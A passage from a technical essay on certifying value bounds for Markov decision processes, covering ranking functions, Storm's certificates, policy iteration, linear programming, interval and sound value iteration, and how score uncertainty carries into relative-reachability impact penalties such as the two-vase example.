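If v is 1 at the target and the policy's update lowers no entry by more than δ′, then v − δ′w is a lower certificate, because its update is at least v − δ′ − δ′(w − 1) = v − δ′w. For a storeroom 50 certain steps away, w is at most 50 at every γ. At γ = 0.999, a residual of 0.00001 then lowers the bound by less than 0.0005, instead of 0.01. This doesn't generally work for upper bounds, because they have to cover policies that never reach the target.

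### Ranking functions and the undiscounted case

The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues use the same idea without a discount. The proof above then fails because it gives only D ≤ D, which holds for any D. The certificates rely instead on the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which implies that an order-preserving operator such as the reachability update has a smallest fixed point, and that this fixed point lies below every vector that the operator doesn't raise. The true reachabilities are the smallest fixed point, so the upper-bound test still works.

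The lower-bound test can accept a false claim at γ = 1. In the room with two vases, suppose the target is "both intact" and the claimed score is 1 for every state. An update leaves every entry at 1, so the claim passes. But the true score is 0 for any state with a broken vase, because nothing in the room can mend it.

The remedy is a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity as a bound on its distance from the target. To certify a lower bound x on the largest probability of reaching the target, three conditions must hold:

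- One update does not lower x anywhere.
- The target may have rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank needs an action that has some chance of leading to a state of lower rank and after which the expected value of x is at least x at the current state.
- Every state where x is positive has a finite rank.

The false claim about the vases now fails, because no sequence of actions leads from a broken vase to "both intact".

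The requirement on the expected value of x prevents an action that the agent would rather not take from supporting a claimed value. Suppose the corridor to the storeroom is bricked up. The robot can wait, or it can try the jump, which works one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves it stuck. Someone claims that the robot can get in with probability 0.5. Waiting keeps that value at 0.5, so the claim passes the update test, and by plain distance the storeroom is one jump away. But the expected value after a jump is only 0.01, so the jump doesn't count towards the rank, and waiting never gets the robot into the storeroom. The claim therefore fails, though a claim of 0.01 would pass.

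These conditions are sufficient because an agent that follows the ranked actions never lowers the expected value of x and always has some chance of reaching the target within a limited number of steps. In a finite model, the agent is therefore certain to end at the target or in a state where x is 0. The starting value of x can't exceed the probability of ending at the target.

When γ is below 1, no ranking function is necessary, because waiting multiplies the claimed value by γ. At γ = 0.99, the update lowers a false claim of 0.5 to 0.495, so the claim fails the test.

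Expected rewards need ranking functions for a different reason. Chatterjee and colleagues add up the rewards collected on the way to a target and, in their main version, count the total as infinite if the agent never reaches it. Updates then tend to leave a vector of infinities unchanged. For the largest expected reward, a lower bound may therefore be infinite only where the ranks prove that some policy can miss the target, and an upper bound may be finite only where they prove that every policy has some chance of reaching it.

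### Generating certificates in Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues extended the model checker Storm to produce these certificates in two ways. One is policy iteration with exact fractions. An update leaves the values it computes unchanged, so those values serve as both upper and lower bounds.

The other is interval iteration in ordinary floating-point numbers. With exact arithmetic, every vector in the two runs would pass its test. Rounding to the nearest number spoils this, because a vector that is wrong in its last digit can fail. Directed rounding helps, and so does smoothing, which keeps a share g of the old vector in every sweep:

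new vector = g · x + (1−g) · Bx

A vector passes the test for the smoothed update exactly when it passes for the ordinary one. Smoothing slows convergence, but it makes each run eventually move strictly in one direction, which leaves some room for rounding errors. The best variant of interval iteration combined directed rounding with smoothing at g = 0.05. Storm then converts the numbers to exact fractions and checks them without rounding. These checks also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

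The test set had 366 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection, and 71 further models with structures that the collection lacks. Each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the two bounds had to agree to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁶ at every state. At least one of the two methods certified 396 of 447 instances, although the test set as described adds up to 437. Each method solved many instances that the other couldn't.

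Producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as ordinary policy iteration and between 1.5 and 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute. The computation usually timed out on models with more than ten million states.

A separate checker can also verify the certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The checker uses exact fractions too. It took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million, and much of that time was spent reading the files. Adding it to policy iteration roughly doubled the running time, and some instances no longer finished. The proof doesn't cover the translation of a model description into an explicit MDP or the code that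 exports and reads files, so a designer still has to trust those parts.

### Certifying discounted scores with an undiscounted checker

This checker can handle discounted scores if we treat the discount factor as a survival probability. Adding the state "over" to the model turns discounted reachability into ordinary reachability. For an auxiliary value, "over" is the target, and the value is the expected reward collected before the agent reaches it. Every policy is certain to reach "over", so infinite values can't occur.

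For reachability, the ranking function is needed only to rule out a positive score for "over". If that score is 0, every state that has a positive score and passes the update test has a finite rank. To see why, consider the highest-scoring state without a finite rank. An action that maintains its expected score can lead only to states without a finite rank, so its score is at most γ times itself and must be 0.

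In a deterministic gridworld, the enlargement doubles the number of transitions, which hardly matters. The relative accuracy also helps with distant options. At γ = 0.9, the storeroom 50 steps away scores 0.005, so two bounds that agree to one part in a million differ by about five billionths.

Storm's running times may not carry over to γ near one, because the experiments used undiscounted problems and interval iteration on the enlarged model still needs a number of sweeps proportional to the effective horizon. The time for the final check doesn't depend on the effective horizon, except that the fractions get slightly longer as it grows.

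A designer could instead use a formally verified solver. The verified interval iteration of Kohlen and colleagues works on the enlarged model. The Isabelle/HOL development behind the checker builds partly on a 2023 paper by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz on formally verified solution methods for MDPs. But unlike a certificate, a verified solver ties the designer to one implementation.

### Policy iteration

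Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, starts with a complete policy and computes its exact values by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches to a better action in every state where an update finds one, and repeats both steps until no state's action changes.

Suppose policy iteration starts with the policy of leaving the dripping tap alone. It computes the exact cost of that policy, finds that repair has a lower cost, and switches. One improvement is enough at every γ, while value iteration needed 6,905 sweeps at γ = 0.999.

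The general guarantee is much weaker. Feinberg and He quote a bound by Scherrer, according to which policy iteration finds an optimal policy within a number of iterations of order

k/(1−γ) · log( 1/(1−γ) )

where k is the number of state-action pairs. Each iteration takes on the order of S³ + S·k operations for S states. For the gridworld at γ = 0.999, the formula gives about 28 million iterations before any constant factor.

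A second argument gives a tighter upper bound on the number of iterations when nearly optimal values are enough. Littman and colleagues point out that if policy iteration and value iteration start from the values of the same policy, policy iteration is at least as close to the optimal values after the same number of iterations. It is therefore guaranteed to compute reachability to within 0.01 after 4,603 iterations at γ = 0.999. This bound still grows with the effective horizon, and each iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration. Neither bound predicts how many iterations a typical problem takes, and Chatterjee and colleagues describe policy iteration as the most efficient exact method in practice.

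Improving all states at once is important in policy iteration. Littman and colleagues describe a family of MDPs, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, on which a version that changes only the lowest-numbered improvable state steps through 2^(N/2−2) policies for N states, whatever the discount factor. For N = 100, that is about 280 trillion policies, even though the first policy and the best one differ in a single state.

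### Linear programming

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The optimal values of a discounted MDP solve this one:

minimise Σ_x u(x), subject to u(x) ≥ r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · u(z) for every state x and action a

The inequalities are exactly the upper-bound test. Every vector that satisfies them is an upper certificate, even if the solver stopped early, and the smallest such vector is V. The variables of the dual program measure how often the agent uses each action, discounted over time. Its solution gives a policy whose values are a lower certificate.

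Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, derive certificates from linear programs for questions with several parts, such as whether the agent can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while the probability of an error stays below 0.2. They note that checking inequalities is easier than checking a policy, because someone given only a policy must first compute its probabilities. Their approach could also be used to check whether a single policy is likely to reach two options. Relative reachability doesn't address this, because it scores each option under that option's own best policy.

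Littman and colleagues explain that linear programming takes time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in the input, including the bits of γ. The running time therefore depends much less on γ than it would if it grew with the effective horizon. Going from γ = 0.999 to γ = 0.999999 adds three decimal digits to the input but makes the effective horizon a thousand times as long.

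Since November 2026, even the dependence on bits has been avoidable. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November. Earlier polynomial methods, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, could take more operations when the input numbers were longer. Littman and colleagues observed in 1995 that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs would give one for MDPs. This gives an algorithm that computes exact discounted values for every γ below 1 in a number of operations polynomial in the states and actions alone. Feinberg and Huang's lump-sum example, which can delay value iteration arbitrarily long, doesn't affect it.

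This settles the theoretical question, but a polynomial bound can still be far too large for practical use. For a gridworld with 1,000 squares, a designer has no obvious reason to prefer the new algorithm to policy iteration.

OpenAI's release also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs. The simplex method moves along the edges of the region that the inequalities describe. According to the conjecture, a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners, but for some regions none exists. MDPs don't have this problem. The corners of the dual program's region correspond to policies, and moving along one edge changes the action in one state, so any two policies are at most S edges apart. The simplex method can still take a long path when a short one exists, as in the hundred-state example, where the first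 policy and the best one are a single edge apart.

### Shortest paths in deterministic worlds

If every transition is deterministic, the reachability score is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the target, so computing it requires no sweeps or linear equations. A backward search from the target finds d for every state in one pass over the transitions. Searching from all 1,000 targets in the gridworld takes about four million steps. The distances don't depend on γ, so the designer can compare 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 without searching again.

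The distances are also their own certificate. The target must have distance 0, and every other state's distance must be 1 plus the smallest distance among the states it can lead to. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that only one assignment satisfies these equations, even when infinite distances are allowed. Checking the equations once therefore proves the scores for every γ, including γ = 1.

The same check still certifies lost options when transitions are random, because an infinite distance means that no policy has any chance of reaching the target. But a finite distance gives little information about the score if success is as unlikely as the one-in-a-million repair.

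When outcomes are random, the best route can also change with γ. In the storeroom with a 50-step corridor and a risky jump, the two routes are equally good when γ^50 = 0.01γ, or γ ≈ 0.91. The jump is better below that value and the corridor is better above it, so no single distance gives the score at every discount.

Auxiliary values are more complicated than distances even without chance. The best policy in a deterministic world follows a path into a loop and repeats it forever, and γ can affect which loop is best. But finding the best policy needn't get harder as γ grows. Feinberg and He cite a proof by Post and Ye that policy iteration on deterministic MDPs takes a number of operations polynomial in the size of the model, regardless of the discount factor. Littman and colleagues describe earlier algorithms by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that are also strongly polynomial for deterministic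 MDPs and run well in parallel.

### Anchored value iteration

One further approach keeps the sweeps and makes the residual fall faster. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, mix a share of the starting guess v_0 into every sweep:

v_k = β_k · v_0 + (1−β_k) · Bv_{k−1}, where β_k = 1/(1 + γ⁻² + γ⁻⁴ + … + γ^(−2k))

At γ = 1 the share β_k is 1/(k+1), so the pull towards the start weakens as the run goes on.

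Suppose the first update doesn't lower the starting guess anywhere, as when the guess is 0 and rewards are non-negative. For γ near one, the residual of anchored value iteration after k sweeps is then at most about 1/(k+1) times the initial distance from the true values. Ordinary value iteration can barely reduce the residual until k is comparable to the effective horizon. With an initial distance of 1 and γ = 0.999, the anchored residual after 99 sweeps is at most 0.011, while the ordinary one can still be 0.9.

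A long corridor with a reward of 1 for entering the storeroom at the end shows where the improvement comes from. If γ = 1 and the robot can only walk forward, the true value of every square is 1. After 99 ordinary sweeps from 0, the nearest 99 squares have the correct value and the rest are still at 0, so the residual is 1, at the hundredth square. Anchored value iteration instead gives a square j steps from the storeroom the value (100 − j)/100. Neighbouring squares then differ by 0.01, so the residual is only 0.01. But the square 50 steps away has the value 0.5, while ordinary value iteration gives it the correct value of 1.

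Lee and Ryu use a corridor like this to prove that no similar method can do much better. After k sweeps from 0, a method that only combines the starting guess with the changes made by earlier updates still leaves a value of 0 somewhere in the corridor. The values therefore drop from 1 to 0 over at most k+1 squares, so at least one drop is 1/(k+1) or more. Anchoring matches this limit exactly at γ = 1, and its guarantee for γ below 1 is within a factor of 4 of the corresponding limit.

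For a certified interval, though, the designer needs an error bound, which is the residual multiplied by 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999, the residual of 0.011 guarantees only that the error is at most 11. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 in a reachability score takes about 6,000 anchored sweeps, compared with 4,603 ordinary ones. Lee and Ryu acknowledge that anchoring does not improve on ordinary value iteration in distance from the true values, and their bound on that distance is worse by a constant factor.

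In the corridor, counting steps gives a tighter bound on the error for a given residual. The robot has to arrive after 50 steps, so a residual of 0.01 can cause an error of at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is exactly the error at this square.

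## What changes when the discount factor is set to one

Ranking functions and anchoring both work at γ = 1, so a designer could drop the discount and score each option by the largest probability of ever reaching it. A storeroom the agent can reach with certainty then scores 1, whether it is 50 or 5,000 steps away. The agent incurs a penalty only for lowering the chance of ever reaching it.

Setting γ to 1 works better for distant storerooms than for vases. In the one-in-a-million repair example, an agent that keeps trying will succeed with probability 1, so at γ = 1 breaking the vases doesn't lower the score for "both intact" at all. At γ = 0.999, breaking them lowers the score from 1 to about 0.001. The undiscounted score is also sensitive to small modelling errors. If the true chance of mending is zero instead of one in a million, the undiscounted score is 1 when it should be 0, while the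 discounted score is off by only about 0.001.

### The limit and the distance from it

Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability tends to undiscounted reachability as γ approaches one. Their proof assumes that the limit exists. It does, because γ^N never falls as γ rises, so discounted reachability never falls either, and it never exceeds 1. A shorter argument proves the theorem and gives the gap between discounted and undiscounted reachability at a given γ.

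Write R_γ for the discounted score and R_1 for the undiscounted one. Under any policy, a run that never arrives contributes 0 to both scores. A run that arrives after N steps contributes γ^N to the first and 1 to the second. R_γ therefore can't exceed R_1. For the other direction, note that

1 − γ^N = (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) ≤ (1−γ) · N

Now take a policy π that maximises the chance of ever arriving. Let M be its expected number of steps, with runs that never arrive counted as 0. Averaging over all runs gives

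R_1 − R_γ ≤ R_1 − E_π[γ^N] ≤ (1−γ) · M

In a finite MDP, we can choose π to be a policy that takes one fixed action in each state. From any state where it can still reach the target, such a policy has at least some fixed positive probability of doing so within as many steps as there are states. Very long successful runs are therefore exponentially rare, so M is finite and the gap goes to zero as γ approaches one.

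M is the probability of success times the average length of a successful run. If several policies maximise the probability of success, the one with the smallest M gives the tightest bound. For the 50-step corridor, M is 50. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.049. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.5 and the true gap is 0.39. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

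A designer who uses a discounted value as a stand-in for R_1 therefore makes two errors. If v_n is the score after n sweeps from 0, then

R_1 − v_n = (R_1 − R_γ) + (R_γ − v_n) ≤ (1−γ) · M + γⁿ

The first term is bias, which more sweeps don't reduce. The second is the error from stopping the iteration early, and it is the only error that a certified interval for R_γ covers. Raising γ reduces the bias but slows convergence.

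The bias bound is also hard to use as a certificate, because M belongs to a policy that maximises the undiscounted chance of success, and finding that policy is part of solving the undiscounted problem. Without M, the designer has a lower bound on R_1 but no upper bound.

### Ten successes in a row

The bias can be large even when the option is certain to be available. Suppose the storeroom has a loft at the top of a ladder with ten rungs. Each attempt to climb a rung takes one time step and succeeds half the time, and any failure sends the robot back to the floor. The robot will eventually reach the loft, so R_1 = 1.

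To find the average time, let E_n be the expected number of steps for n rungs. The robot first has to climb n−1 rungs and then attempt one more, and half the time it has to start again:

E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + ½ · E_n, so E_n = 2 · (E_(n−1) + 1)

With E_0 = 0 this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2^(n+1) − 2 in general. For ten rungs it is 2,046 steps. The discounted score follows from the same reasoning:

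R_n = R_(n−1) · γ · (½ + ½ · R_n), so R_n = ½γR_(n−1) / (1 − ½γR_(n−1)), with R_0 = 1

| γ | Score of the loft | True gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 205 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.99999 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that saws through the ladder loses 0.04 in the sum inside relative reachability. A certificate for that number can be correct even if the number isn't what the designer wanted. The score is right if the designer meant slow options to count for little, but it is wrong by a factor of more than twenty if the designer chose 0.99 because it seemed close enough to 1.

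Each extra rung roughly doubles the climbing time, and the discount has to keep up. This table gives the smallest γ at which the score is within 0.01 of the truth:

| Rungs | Average steps | γ needed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.995 | 199 |
| 5 | 62 | 0.99984 | about 6,100 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 0.999995 | about 203,000 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 0.9999999952 | about 208 million |

The effective horizon has to be about 99 times the average climbing time, so 1−γ must shrink exponentially with the number of rungs. No γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for every model. The size of the model is a poor guide to how close γ must be, since the ten-rung ladder needs only eleven states.

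Iterating with such a γ also takes no fewer sweeps than iterating with γ = 1. Suppose the designer wants a total error of at most 0.01 for ten rungs and allows half of it for bias. The bias bound then requires 1−γ of about 0.0000024, for which the general formula gives about 2.2 million sweeps. Paired runs from 0 and 1 would come within 0.005 of each other much sooner, after about 10,750 sweeps, because the gap at the floor is γⁿ times the probability of still being on the ladder, and that probability shrinks much faster than γⁿ. At γ = 1 there is no bias, so the two runs only need to come within 0.01 of each other, which takes about 9,400 sweeps.

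### Loops that hold the upper bound at one

The two runs meet on the ladder because the high run starts at the true score, 1. In other models they may never meet. Without a discount, the Bellman operator still never moves two guesses further apart, but it doesn't always bring them closer together, and it can leave more than one vector unchanged.

In the bricked-up corridor example, the robot can wait or jump, and the true undiscounted score is 0.01. The low run reaches this score in one sweep. The high run starts at 1, and each sweep keeps the larger of the value of waiting, which is the old guess of 1, and the value of jumping, which is 0.01, so it stays at 1 forever. Every number from 0.01 to 1 solves the equation for this state. With γ = 0.99, the high run falls and reaches the true discounted score of 0.0099 after 460 sweeps.

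Such loops are unavoidable for an impact measure, because the baseline usually requires an action that does nothing. In any state that doesn't change by itself, that action is a loop. There is also a loop wherever an agent can walk back and forth between two squares.

In model checking, such a loop is called an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, remove these loops before iterating. Their algorithm finds the loops by starting with all the states and dropping every action that might leave the set. It then splits the remaining states into groups in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and repeats both steps on each group until nothing changes. This takes polynomial time and uses only the graph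 of possible transitions, so the sizes of the probabilities don't matter.

The algorithm then merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that can leave it. Except for the target, all components with no way out become one state with score 0. In the example, the algorithm keeps the jump and removes waiting at the square in front of the gap. The high run falls to 0.01 in one sweep.

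Merging doesn't change the scores, because the agent can move with certainty to whichever state in the component has the best exit. This is true only at γ = 1, since discounting these extra steps lowers the value. Haddad and Monmege prove that the merged model has exactly one solution, so the runs from 0 and from 1 both converge to it. Their interval iteration stops when the two runs are close enough. They also show why a more common preparation, which only finds the states with probability 0 or 1, is not enough. In their example, a loop with a true score of 0.5 remains after this preparation, and a score of 1 also solves the equations. They add that a reference work on model checking gets this wrong.

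Kohlen and colleagues simplified the merging step while checking the method by computer, and gave an argument for a claim that the original proof had only asserted. Their verified code doesn't yet include merging, so a designer who uses it must trust an unverified program for that step.

For relative reachability, merging states can make the problem much smaller. For example, a robot might walk freely between 1,000 squares in a room with ten vases, which it can break but not mend. There are 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases, so the model has about a million states. At γ = 1, the 1,000 states that share a combination form a single component. They also have the same score as targets, because a robot that can reach one of them can reach the rest. The designer therefore needs about a thousand merged states and a thousand targets, instead of a million of each. If the robot's attempts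 to break a vase always succeed, every score is 0 or 1, and a graph search finds it without any sweeps. A discount rules out this merging, because scores then depend on the distance to each square.

### A false stop at one thousandth

Haddad and Monmege also give an example in which the low run is badly misleading on its own. A process starts in the middle of a row of 21 states and moves left or right with equal probability. From then on, each step takes it further in the same direction with probability ½ and otherwise returns it to the middle. The left end is the target and the right end is a trap, so by symmetry the true probability of reaching the target from the middle is ½.

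They ran ordinary value iteration, starting from 0, in PRISM, a widely used model checker, with a threshold of 0.001. It stopped after 10 sweeps and returned 0.00098. When they measured the change relative to the current value, it stopped after 780 sweeps and returned 0.198. In both cases PRISM reported that the iteration had converged. Their own program for interval iteration took 10,548 sweeps and returned an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

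The first answer would be a serious error in an impact measure, because it puts the chance of keeping an option near zero when the chance is actually even. An action that destroyed the option would then receive almost no penalty.

### Sound value iteration

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a smaller example of the same failure, an MDP with a true value of 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, still without any guarantee. Interval iteration was correct in both programs but took about 300,000 sweeps.

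Their alternative gets more out of each sweep. For a fixed policy, let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. Let y_k(s) be the probability that after k steps the outcome is still open, so that the process is neither at the target nor in a state that can't reach it. If no open state has a score above u, then

R_1(s) ≤ x_k(s) + y_k(s) · u

Interval iteration in effect uses u = 1. Sound value iteration finds a better u by applying the inequality to the open state with the highest score. Call that score R. It is at most x_k + y_k · R, and solving for R gives

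R ≤ x_k / (1 − y_k)

The designer doesn't know which state this is, but the largest such ratio over all open states is a valid upper bound u. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a valid lower bound ℓ. The interval for s then has width y_k(s) · (u − ℓ), so it can be narrow even while most runs are still open.

The paper gives a small example chain with three open states and no choice of action. After three sweeps, the values of x_k in the three states are 0.00003, 0.003 and 0.3, and those of y_k are 0.99996, 0.996 and 0.6. The ratio x_k / (1 − y_k) is 0.75 in all three states, which is the exact answer, even though a run from the first state is still open with probability 0.99996.

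Choices between actions make the upper bound harder to maintain. When u is high, an action that is likely to leave the outcome undecided looks good, but a different action may look better when u is lower. Quatmann and Katoen therefore track the value of u at which the chosen actions would stop being best, and never lower u below it. In one of their examples, the true maximum is 0.5, and after two sweeps the upper bound is 0.75 with this safeguard but would have been 0.29 from the ratios alone.

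Sound value iteration took fewer sweeps and less time than interval iteration on almost all of 130 test problems, run at a precision of 10⁻⁶ on one 2 GHz processor core. The average speed-up was about 20 per cent, and the gains were largest on problems that needed many sweeps. A version that handles one strongly connected part of the model at a time was the fastest of the sound methods. It was competitive in speed with ordinary value iteration, which does not guarantee the accuracy of its result.

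Sound value iteration helps less when the open states have very different true scores. In the row of 21 states, the state next to the target has a true score of 0.75 and the one next to the trap has 0.25. Since u can't fall below 0.75 and ℓ can't rise above 0.25, the interval is never narrower than half the probability that the run is still open. By this arithmetic, sound value iteration would need about 9,500 sweeps, while interval iteration needed 10,548.

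It also requires the same merging of loops beforehand, as *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) points out. That paper's method runs ordinary value iteration, treats the result as a lower bound, guesses an upper bound and tests the guess with the one-update check for upper certificates. If the guess fails, the method runs more sweeps and tries again. On difficult problems, the retries can make it slower than either of the other two methods.

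### What determines the number of sweeps

With no discount (γ = 1), the number of sweeps depends on how soon a run in the model either succeeds or can no longer succeed. For the storeroom door that opens on one attempt in a thousand, the low run has an error of 0.999ⁿ after n sweeps. It takes 4,603 sweeps to come within 0.01, the same number that the general formula gives for γ = 0.999. For the one-in-a-million repair, the low run would need about 4.6 million sweeps.

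Haddad and Monmege's general bound uses two numbers. The first, η, is the smallest positive transition probability in the merged model. The second, I, is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of finishing, from every state. That chance is at least η^I, so every I sweeps reduce the width of the interval by at least the factor 1 − η^I. A width of ε is certain after

I · ⌈ ln ε / ln(1 − η^I) ⌉

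sweeps. For small η^I this is about ln(1/ε) times I/η^I, which takes the place of the effective horizon. In the row of 21 states, η is ½ and I is 10. The bound is about 71,000 sweeps for ε = 0.001, nearly seven times the number that interval iteration used.

The bound can be far worse than that. Suppose each step along the 50-step corridor fails one time in ten and leaves the robot where it was. Then η is 0.1 and I is 50, so the bound for ε = 0.01 is about 2 × 10⁵² sweeps, while the actual number is 62. The formula assumes that the process can finish only through a series of the least likely transitions, but the robot moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step.

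Long runs of bad luck occur in some models, such as the ladder, but they are uncommon in standard benchmarks. Kohlen and colleagues ran their verified interval iteration on 49 problems with between one million and a hundred million states, and every one reached a precision of 10⁻⁶ within ten minutes.

A designer who needs the exact probability can keep running sweeps until the interval contains only one fraction with a small enough denominator to be that probability. Haddad and Monmege bound the number of sweeps this takes by 8N³ · ⌈(1/η)^N · log₂ d⌉, where N is the number of states and d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. For the 21 states, this is about 1.6 × 10¹¹. The older bound they improve on gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶.

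In 2026 Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main methods for undiscounted problems in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. Without a discount, value iteration and policy iteration can both take exponential time, while linear programming still takes polynomial time. They found no single best method in practice, and recommend optimistic value iteration as a default. They also constructed a simple family of MDPs on which every floating-point linear programming solver they tried gave wrong results. Policy iteration can also give wrong results if it evaluates its policies only approximately.

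### Undiscounted auxiliary values

For auxiliary values, undiscounted totals can be infinite, so the designer first has to decide what γ = 1 should mean. One choice is to add up rewards only until the agent reaches an end state. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* extends interval iteration to such totals. Since 1 is no longer always a safe starting value for the high run, a safe value is usually found by bounding how often the agent can visit each state. Sound value iteration does not require that starting value.

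Another choice is the long-run reward per step, which Krakovna and colleagues use in a version of reachability for worlds too large to require an exact match with the target. The agent earns e^(−δ) at each step, where δ measures how far the current state is from the target. If each vase in the wrong condition adds 1 to δ, the agent earns 0.37 per step in a room that differs from the target by one vase. They show that the discounted total, multiplied by 1−γ, tends to the best long-run similarity as γ approaches one, provided that the limits in their proof exist. At γ = 1, this score ignores both temporary resemblance and how long the agent takes to get close to the target.

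## From bounds on values to bounds on the penalty

A certified interval bounds one score, for one starting state and one target or auxiliary reward. An impact penalty combines many scores through differences, averages and sometimes a division, and these operations change how much uncertainty remains. In what follows, γ is below 1 and every interval is at most ε wide, so any number the designer picks from an interval is within ε of the true score.

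### Relative reachability

Write L(x; y) and U(x; y) for the certified lower and upper bounds on R(x; y). The penalty's term for target y is max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), where s′ is the baseline state and s the current one. The term never falls when the baseline score rises and never rises when the current score does. Its upper bound therefore takes the upper bound at the baseline and the lower bound at the current state, and its lower bound does the opposite:

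max( L(s′; y) − U(s; y), 0 ) ≤ term for y ≤ max( U(s′; y) − L(s; y), 0 )

The two ends are at most 2ε apart, so averaging them over all targets gives bounds on the penalty d that are also at most 2ε apart.

The errors of value iteration often share a cause, so averaging a thousand of them may not shrink the typical error about thirtyfold, as it would if they were independent. Suppose the agent has let the jammed door, which opens on one attempt in a thousand, fall shut behind it, while in the baseline the agent is still on the other side. Every target beyond the door then depends on the same slow-to-compute score. Value iteration started from 0 underestimates all of these targets, so it overestimates every loss and therefore their average.

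Averaging does shrink the penalty itself. In a world with 1,000 states, suppose an action destroys one option with a score close to 1 and changes no other score. The true penalty is about 0.001. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are

(1 − 0.02)/1000 ≈ 0.00098 and (1 + 999 × 0.02)/1000 ≈ 0.021

The lower bound is good because the truncation at zero stops the other 999 terms from pulling it down. The upper bound is about twenty times too high. An action that changes no score could have an upper bound of 0.02, so the designer can't yet prove that destroying the option has the larger penalty. The proof requires (1−2ε)/1000 > 2ε, or ε below about 0.0005. The general formula gives 757 sweeps for this width at γ = 0.99 and 7,599 at γ = 0.999, compared with 459 and 4,603 for a width of 0.01.

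The agent's reward multiplies this uncertainty by β. At β = 300, the largest value Krakovna and colleagues tried, intervals of width 0.01 leave the deduction uncertain by up to 6, compared with a task reward of 50.

Subtracting intervals also ignores any connection between the two scores. If an action leads to the same state as doing nothing, s = s′ and the penalty is 0, but the formula gives an upper bound of up to ε. A program should check for this case. The designer can also reduce the error of a single estimate by using the lower bound for both scores. Each bound is too low by at most ε, so their difference is off by at most ε instead of 2ε.

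Inaction rollouts don't widen the intervals. The rollout value (1−γ_roll) Σ_k γ_roll^k V(s_k) is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so it is also known to within ε. Cutting the rollout off after K states adds at most γ_roll^K for scores between 0 and 1. A designer who computes the average recursively should use

RV(s) = (1−γ_roll) · V(s) + γ_roll · RV(next state under inaction)

The recursion in Krakovna and colleagues' paper multiplies the second term by 1−γ_roll again. If nothing in the world moves and γ_roll = 0.99, this would reduce a score of 1 to about 0.01.

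Some model checkers can bound a difference between reachabilities directly. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) treat each target as a positive or negative reward and optimise the total. They prove that with two different starting states, the problem splits into one optimisation per state, because a policy with memory can depend on where it started. Relative reachability already scores each state under its own best policy, so the method gains nothing here in that case.

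Using a separate policy for each target also keeps the computation manageable when there are many targets. If one policy had to serve k targets, the model would have to record which of them the agent had already visited, and could grow by a factor of 2^k. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a single policy can make the reachabilities of several targets add up to at least 1 is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

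### The room with two vases

In the room with two vases, the penalty for breaking the left one is (1+γ)/4. Krakovna and colleagues compute it term by term from exact scores. Suppose the designer instead has only intervals of width ε for these scores. Without any computation, the designer still knows that a target's score from itself is exactly 1, that no score is below 0, and that the score from any other state is at most γ, because that state is at least one step from the target.

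| Target | Score at the baseline | Score now | True term | Bounds on the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1−ε to 1 |
| Left broken | γ | 1 | 0 | exactly 0 |
| Right broken | γ | 0 | γ | γ−2ε to γ |
| Both broken | γ² | γ | 0 | 0 to at most ε |

If the last term is known to be 0, the penalty lies between (1+γ−3ε)/4 and (1+γ)/4. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the range is 0.4675 to 0.475, and the upper end is exact.

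The last term needs more care. Breaking the left vase brings "both broken" one step closer, so its score rises from γ² to γ and the truncation should discard the gain. But the upper bound at the baseline can be as high as γ² + ε, and the lower bound at the current state as low as γ − ε. Subtracting them gives

(γ² + ε) − (γ − ε) = 2ε − γ(1−γ)

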